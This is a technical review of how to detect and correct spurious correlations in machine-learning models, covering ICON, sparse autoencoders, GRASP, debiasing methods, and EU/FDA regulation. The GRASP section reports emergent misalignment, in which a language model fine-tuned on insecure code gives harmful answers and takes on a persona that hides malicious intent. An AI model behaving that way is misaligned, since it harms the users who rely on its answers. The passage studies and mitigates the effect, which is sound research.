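When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns their shared variance to the one with the larger weight. This is a convention, because no calculation on the same data can determine which concept the overlap belongs to. A model might use both sex and income, and ICON would then understate the role of income. The label is also on the list of concepts, so a shortcut that almost always matches the label could lose most of its share to the label.

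A large unexplained remainder is a warning that the model may rely on something missing from the list, or that the layer may encode a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot detect. ICON does not distinguish between the two. Individual probes give no such warning, even when the list is incomplete.

### How well ICON works

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images, where they could change each concept and measure its true effect on every layer. They had a pool of 100 concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the images, though many were correlated with concepts that did. Each audit used 30 concepts and 500 images. The table shows the median error over 90 networks for ICON and for the best of seven rival methods at each layer, where 0 means a perfect match with the true shares and 1 means complete disagreement:

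| Layer | ICON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Probes are at a disadvantage in this comparison because their scores are not shares of variance. The best competing methods were regressions that do measure variance, so a difference in scale does not fully explain ICON's advantage at the internal layers. An error of 0.34 is still considerable because it means ICON assigned about a third of the total importance to the wrong concepts.

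The next test used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers pasted the round outline of a microscope lens onto 0% to 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version of the data. As the proportion of melanoma images with the outline increased, the outline's share of the importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, excluding unexplained variance. Only 10% of the melanomas in the audit images had the outline, which made the outline easier to separate from the disease. An auditor with only the original, strongly correlated data would find them harder to separate.

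The researchers also audited the network that had never seen the lens in training, using images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers at every correlation. Linear probes assigned it more as the correlation rose, up to 12%. Early layers of this network encoded the lens, since it was visible in the images, but later layers filtered it out. In a network that had learned the shortcut, the lens kept a large share of the importance through to the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers rather than just one.

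### Two audits of brain scans

After testing ICON on simulations and skin images, where they knew the right answer in advance, the researchers used it on two questions where they did not. One was whether a network could detect binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network told binge drinkers from others with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, which might suggest that drinking had left a faint trace in the brain.

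ICON found that sex explained more of the network's output than any other concept, and that drinking explained almost nothing beyond what sex did. A probe also ranked sex highly, but gave importance to drinking and several health variables too. The researchers then retrained the network on a subset of the data where sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, which erased two thirds of the improvement over guessing. Having less training data may have caused some of the drop, but the drop fits ICON's finding that the network mostly used sex.

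The other network estimated people's age from brain scans. Researchers hope the gap between estimated and actual age can reveal disease, which would not work if the estimate depended on the scanner. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the output to age and less than 1% to other concepts. A probe ranked employment status highest after age, presumably because older people are more likely to be retired. An independent statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the estimate after accounting for age and the other leading concepts. It did find links for three other concepts, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

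The remaining 22% of the variance was unexplained, and much of it is probably the gap between estimated and actual age, the quantity researchers want to use. The audit therefore rules out a large linear effect of the 30 listed concepts, but it cannot show whether the gap reflects disease or an unrecorded feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

ICON cannot identify a concept that is missing from its list. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list from a model's activations. It is a small network trained to turn each set of activations *x* into a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then reconstruct *x* from *z*. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps only the *k* largest numbers in *z* and sets the rest to zero. Researchers hope that each number, called a latent, will then stand for one concept that people can recognise. They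 usually work out what that concept is by looking at the inputs that activate the latent, often with help from a language model.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes trained on these latents outperform ordinary probes trained on a language model's activations. Across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, adding the latents gave no consistent improvement, even with little training data, uneven classes or wrong labels.

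In tests of eight tasks on shifted data, such as translated text, the latents often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translation, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. In two tasks, removing latents that a language model judged spurious raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, recovering only a small part of the loss.

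The latents did help to expose a spurious feature. In a data set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They could have found this without the autoencoder, because the ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of other text.

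Kantamneni and colleagues cite more encouraging work from 2024, in which latents helped to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Their own experiments measure only how useful latents are for probing. An auditor may still find it convenient to browse a list of labelled latents, as long as the labels are right. One latent that responded to Italian concepts was wrongly labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

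Autoencoders also depend on their training data, so they can inherit the same kind of gap they are supposed to reveal. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a latent for refusing requests that was found with chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also warn that if profession and gender are strongly correlated in an autoencoder's training data, a latent that seems to link them may have a different function in text without that correlation.

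*At the Edge of Understanding* (June 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can detect small changes in prompts that lower a language model's performance, and that models infer spurious concepts from unfamiliar inputs. Developers could also use sparse autoencoders to flag unfamiliar inputs, even if this does not identify a shortcut learned in training.

### Finding a shortcut in the weights during fine-tuning

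Developers can also look for spurious correlations by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, May 2026) describes GRASP, a method that searches the change in the weights for a spurious factor without any labels for it.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take their main example from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the researchers presented the same kind of code as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned two things together from the original data, the coding task and the persona of someone hiding malicious intent. No training example had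 the task without the persona, so the data had an empty cell like the ones in the two-hospital example.

The data alone cannot separate the two, so GRASP relies on three assumptions:

- The spurious factor is coherent. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction and differs only in how strongly.
- The task is complex. Its effect on the weights is spread over many directions, as when insecure code includes many unrelated kinds of vulnerability.
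- The spurious factor is surprising. The original model did not expect it to accompany the task, so it changes the weights much more strongly than the task does.

If these assumptions hold, the strongest single direction in the weight change should be close to the spurious factor. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition gives this direction as a pair of vectors, $u_1$ for the output side and $v_1$ for the input side. The paper measures the match by the cosine of the angle between $u_1$ and the factor's true output vector, multiplied by the corresponding cosine for $v_1$ (both without their signs). Let *s* be the average strength of the spurious factor, *t* the strength of the task's average effect, and *r* the number of directions over which that effect is spread. With enough training examples, the paper proves that approximately

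$$\text{match} \ge 1 - \frac{2t}{s\sqrt{r}},$$

where 1 would be a perfect match. If the spurious factor is ten times as strong as the task and the task is spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96. If the two are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, using a method called LoRA that learns a compact change to each weight matrix. It finds the strongest direction in each change, discards the fine-tuned model and starts again from the original. This time, it removes the part of every update that lies along that direction:

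$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, u_1v_1^\top\rangle\, u_1v_1^\top.$$

The original model keeps whatever it already knew about the factor, but fine-tuning cannot easily strengthen its reliance on it.

| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary fine-tuning | With GRASP | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
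| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice from Reddit, mostly right-leaning | 0.473 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. The task scores for the first two rows measure how well the model learned its training task, which was writing insecure code or giving subtly wrong medical advice. On insecure code, GRASP also did better than a version that used labelled examples to find the direction. That version reduced misaligned answers to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but the rate rose to 3.3% after two.

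The other two results are less clear. The medical figures correspond to roughly 20 and 4 misaligned answers out of 800. In the political test, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336 before any fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift. The original model's financial advice scored 1.69, which means fine-tuning on the Reddit data made the advice worse with or without GRASP.

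Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose data sets in which their assumptions were plausible. In all three, one direction in the weight change was clearly stronger than the rest. Developers can check their own models for such a direction, but a narrow task could also produce one, and GRASP would then suppress the skill they wanted to teach. The researchers therefore suggest inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the task to judge whether it is spurious.

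## Deciding whether a model may be used on people

In the European Union and the United States, regulators set some of the conditions for using a model on people. These conditions deal mainly with the data and overall performance, and much less with which features the model relies on.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants and many medical devices. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance" with the Act, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*.

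Article 10 also requires the data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must reflect the setting in which people will use the system.

These requirements should catch the worst gaps, such as a COVID-19 data set whose positive X-rays all come from one source and whose negative ones all come from another. But representative data can still contain a spurious correlation. Suppose a developer builds a pneumonia detector only for the two hospitals in the earlier table and trains it on a representative sample of their patients. The marker will still predict the diagnosis 80% of the time, because hospital A treats more of the ill patients. A model that relies on the marker will miss the ill patients at hospital B.

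The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission wanted the start to depend on whether the standards were available, but the Council and Parliament chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin even if there is still no agreed standard for checking data.

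The amendment also makes some audits easier. To test whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, an auditor usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct biases, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

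### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, the main document is a January 2025 draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medical devices that contain AI. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final FDA guidance is not binding.

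The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends what companies should submit when they apply to sell a device. Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists the topics, which include risk assessment, data management, validation and monitoring after the device is on the market. MedTech Dive reports that the draft raises the concern that a model could learn spurious features of images from a particular scanner or clinical site. The draft recommends describing the data sets, including the patients' demographic characteristics, and covers testing in subgroups of patients.

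Neither the AI Act nor the FDA draft specifically requires developers to test whether a model relies on a shortcut. The AI Act requires them to test high-risk systems against metrics set in advance and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the FDA draft asks for performance results and documentation. A careful developer might therefore test for shortcuts, but another could describe both hospitals in detail and report accuracy for men and women without ever swapping a marker on an X-ray. Screening with a tool such as G-AUDIT would fit the documentation that regulators ask for, but testing reliance takes edits like those UNMASK automates.

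The rules for devices based on generative AI are at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate these devices before approval and monitor them afterwards.

### What published studies report

Published studies often lack even basic results for subgroups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. They counted how many studies gave the number of patients by sex, age group, or race and ethnicity, and how many of those also gave the product's performance for each group:

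| Characteristic | Studies with patient numbers | Also with performance per group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age group | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 77 |

The 77 studies in the last row cover only 52 of the 252 products. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-sponsored ones were significantly more likely to report results by subgroup. Approval doesn't require publication, so companies may have given regulators unpublished results, but a hospital choosing a product can't check those.

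An overall score leaves a lot of room for failure in a subgroup. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity (the share of ill patients that a product detects) that a subgroup could have:

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S_{\text{overall}}}{x}.$$

Here *x* is the subgroup's share of the patients, and the formula assumes that every missed case belongs to that subgroup. One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. Its sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, as Asian patients did in a typical data set, it could be zero. (Strictly, *x* should be the group's share of the ill patients, which may differ from its share of all patients.)

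These are worst cases and do not show that the product is biased. The same formula applies to minority groups defined by a spurious feature.

Many data sets are too small to show whether a model detects disease equally well in different groups of patients. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs 139 ill patients in each group to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex. One tuberculosis study with this rate had only 1,232 patients in total. Of the 21 tuberculosis data sets that Walston and colleagues checked, 14 may be too small to compare men and women.

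Results by sex or age would not reveal that a product relies on a scanner or hospital marker. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined the package inserts of products approved in Japan. Only three products (15%) reported results by scanner manufacturer, and none reported results by site. One system for finding lung nodules detected 65% of them on one manufacturer's equipment and 69% on another's, and false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient. Such differences may come from image quality rather than a shortcut, but users need to know about them either way.

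### Collecting the missing cases

If an audit finds a spurious feature, the most direct remedy is to collect cases where that feature predicts the wrong label. For the two-hospital detector, these are healthy patients at hospital A and ill patients at hospital B. Developers can add some of these cases to the training data and use the rest to test whether the new model still uses the marker.

The test alone may require many patients. In the NIH X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 20% of the patients with a collapsed lung had no chest drain. At that rate, a developer would need about 695 patients with a collapsed lung to find the 139 without a drain needed for a reasonably precise estimate. Looking for X-rays taken before treatment would be easier.

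When collecting enough new cases is impossible, developers can try to get more out of the few they have, or create artificial ones.

### Group DRO, last-layer retraining and CFKD

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the average loss of the group that does worst, instead of the average over all examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i).$$

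Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters and $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group *g*. In practice, the method shifts its attention gradually:

1. Give every group the same weight $q_g$.
2. Calculate each group's average loss $L_g$.
3. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where *η* is a small positive number, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$, and go back to step 2.

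If there are two groups, *η* is 0.1, and the groups' losses stay at 0.1 and 1.0, the group with the higher loss has 71% of the weight after ten rounds. Reweighting no longer helps once a large network has memorised its minority examples, because their training loss is then close to zero. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation or early stopping. It also needs a group label for every training example.

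Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network. The idea is that the earlier layers have already learned to recognise the core feature, and the last layer merely gives it too little weight:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Put together a small data set with the same number of examples from every group, preferably examples that the network has not seen.
3. Freeze all the layers except the last, and retrain that layer on the balanced set.

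DFR is quick, but the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. With four groups and eight examples in the smallest, the set has 32 examples. DFR also cannot help if the earlier layers never learned the core feature, which may happen when simplicity bias is extreme.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new examples for the groups that are too small:

1. For each image, use an image generator to make a small, realistic change that flips the model's answer.
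2. Ask an expert to label the changed image.
3. If the expert gives it the original label, the model has changed its answer for a bad reason. Add the changed image to the training data with the original label.
4. If the expert agrees that the label has changed, discard the image.
5. Retrain the model on the larger data set, and repeat if necessary.

For example, a model might change its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" when a watermark becomes darker. The expert sees that the person is still not smiling, and the image becomes a new example of an unsmiling face with a dark watermark. CFKD doesn't need group labels and can work even when a minority group is empty. The expert's labels add information that the original data lacked, so this doesn't contradict the earlier argument that no learner can separate two features that always occur together.

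### How well the methods work with little data

Delzer and Bender compared these methods under difficult conditions, along with two methods from the ClArC family. Both ClArC methods find a direction in the network's activations that represents the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes this direction from the activations. RR-ClArC penalises the model during further training if its output is sensitive to the direction.

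The comparison used five data sets:

| Data set | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is a celebrity smiling? | Darkness of an added watermark |
| Blond | Does a celebrity have blond hair? | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does a tissue image show breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

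Delzer and Bender made two versions of each data set except Follicles, with 800 training and 200 validation images each. In the "two-sided" version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the "one-sided" version, one class had this imbalance and the other was evenly split. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles had 1,507 images in total and a less extreme, natural correlation.

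The table shows each method's accuracy, as a percentage, averaged over the four groups in the test data. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Data set | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
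| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond, two-sided | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, one-sided | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Camelyon17, two-sided | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

CFKD was the most consistent method, with the best result in six of the nine cases and the second-best in two more. It failed on one-sided Camelyon17, where the average did not improve and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why, partly because judging the generated tissue images takes a specialist.

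The comparison favours CFKD in several ways. A model trained on balanced data labelled the changed images in place of a human expert, so CFKD benefited indirectly from data the other methods did not have. DFR had to reuse training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly, so it had little to correct. Group DRO normally trains a model from scratch, but here it had to repair one that was already biased. Both researchers have also worked on CFKD. The ranking could easily change with more data or a real expert.

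For a decision about patients, worst-group accuracy matters more than the ranking. On the medical data sets, the best worst-group accuracy that any method reached was 68.7% on two-sided Camelyon17, 75.6% on the one-sided version and 70.8% on Follicles. These were large improvements in most cases, but a model that is wrong about a quarter or more of one group of patients would still be hard to justify. (The Follicles figures are rough, because the test set had only about 150 images.)

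### Group labels and the choice of model

All the methods except CFKD depend on group labels, which real data sets often lack. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, which sorts attribution maps into clusters, but got usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. The labels were almost perfect for Squares, but on two-sided Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that had 10, and only 20% of the assignments were right. SpRAy produced no usable labels for Blond.

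SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature other than the intended one. On Camelyon17 it picked out images with a black bar, and on Blond it often grouped people by background colour. These may also have been spurious features, which would be useful for an auditor to know about, but finding them didn't help to correct the intended one. Fully automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers did a lot of manual work, mostly drawing the clusters by hand, and they knew which feature they were looking for. A developer who doesn't know the feature would probably do worse.

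Correcting a model with poor labels can make it less accurate. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised the average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy.

Even with perfect labels, developers have to choose between many versions of the corrected model, and they can't do this reliably with only a few minority cases. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is no better than a coin toss on two minority groups with two images each has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 72%.

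This problem appeared in the experiments on one-sided Blond, where the version of P-ClArC with the best validation score did not perform best on the test data. It also appeared on Follicles with SpRAy labels, where choosing a version of RR-ClArC by its validation score was about as good as choosing at random. Methods with few settings, such as DFR and Group DRO, were less affected because there were fewer versions to choose from. If new minority cases are scarce, it may therefore be better to keep more of them for validation and testing and use fewer for training.

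For devices already on the market, retraining also raises the question of regulatory approval. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let companies get certain future changes approved in advance. A retrained model still needs new tests because models from the same training procedure can behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues showed.

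### When removing a spurious feature does harm

Removing a spurious feature can make a model less accurate, and accuracy may fall more for some groups than for others. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this for linear regression in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They studied models with more weights than training examples, where the core features determine the label exactly and training picks the smallest weights that fit the data.

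A made-up example shows how this works. Let the label and the spurious feature *s* depend on three core features:

$$y = 2z_1 + z_2 + z_3, \qquad s = z_1 + z_2 - z_3.$$

The training data have a gap, because $z_2$ and $z_3$ are zero for every patient. A model without *s* learns the rule $2z_1$. In the training data, *s* always equals $z_1$, so a model with *s* can fit the data with smaller weights by dividing the effect between them. It learns $z_1 + s$, which for new patients is the same as $2z_1 + z_2 - z_3$. The two models then make different errors:

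| New patients | Error without *s* | Error with *s* |
|---|---|---|
| $z_2 = 1$, $z_3 = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| $z_2 = 0$, $z_3 = 1$ | 1 | 2 |

If 90% of new patients are of the kind in the first row, removing *s* raises the average error from 0.2 to 1, though it lowers the error for the other 10% from 2 to 1. The spurious feature carried useful information about $z_2$ and misleading information about $z_3$.

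Khani and Liang found similar effects in more complex models that classified toxic comments and photographs of celebrities. Removing a spurious feature could lower accuracy even if the feature was equally common with each label, so balancing the data does not rule this out. Removing one spurious feature could also make a model more vulnerable to others.

One reply is that the loss comes from the gap in the data. If the training patients had also varied in $z_2$ and $z_3$, the model without *s* would have learned the correct rule and made no errors. A model with *s* would still have given *s* a weight of 0.5. Removing *s* would then protect the model if the link later changed, without reducing its accuracy.

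Keeping *s* also helps only while its link to the core features holds. If *s* equals $z_1 - z_2 + z_3$ at another hospital, the errors of the model with *s* swap, and its average error for the same mix of patients rises from 0.2 to 1.8, while the average error of the model without *s* stays at 1. Whether to remove *s* therefore depends on how likely the link is to change where people will use the model.

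Khani and Liang also propose robust self-training, a way to remove the feature without losing overall accuracy. A model that uses *s* first predicts labels for many unlabelled cases. A second model then learns from these predictions and the original data, but without access to *s*. In the example, if the unlabelled patients vary in all three core features, the second model learns the rule $2z_1 + z_2 - z_3$. It has the same average error of 0.2 as the model with *s*, and a change in *s* can no longer affect it. However, it also copies the error of 2 for the patients with $z_3 = 1$, who would be better off with the model that never used *s*.

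Delzer and Bender's results show a small trade-off of this kind on two-sided Blond, where DFR raised average group accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4. Developers should therefore compare every group's accuracy before and after a correction. If a correction helps one group at the expense of another, somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and they can't do so from the average alone.

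### Restricting use or rejecting the model

If retraining does not work well enough, developers can limit the model to settings where the spurious feature is constant. A pneumonia detector that relies on hospital markers could be useful within a single hospital, where all the images have the same marker. Developers should judge it by its score within that hospital, which for Zech and colleagues' model was well below its score on images pooled across hospitals. The hospital would also have to check for differences between its own departments and scanners, and repeat the tests when it buys new equipment.

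A restriction is no use if it excludes the people who need the model. Limiting the collapsed-lung detector to patients with a chest drain would make its score look better, but doctors have already diagnosed those patients.

Developers should reject a model if its errors could seriously harm a group of people whom they can neither test it on nor exclude from its use. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s rejected their neural networks because they could not find out which other patients doctors would wrongly send home if they relied on the networks.
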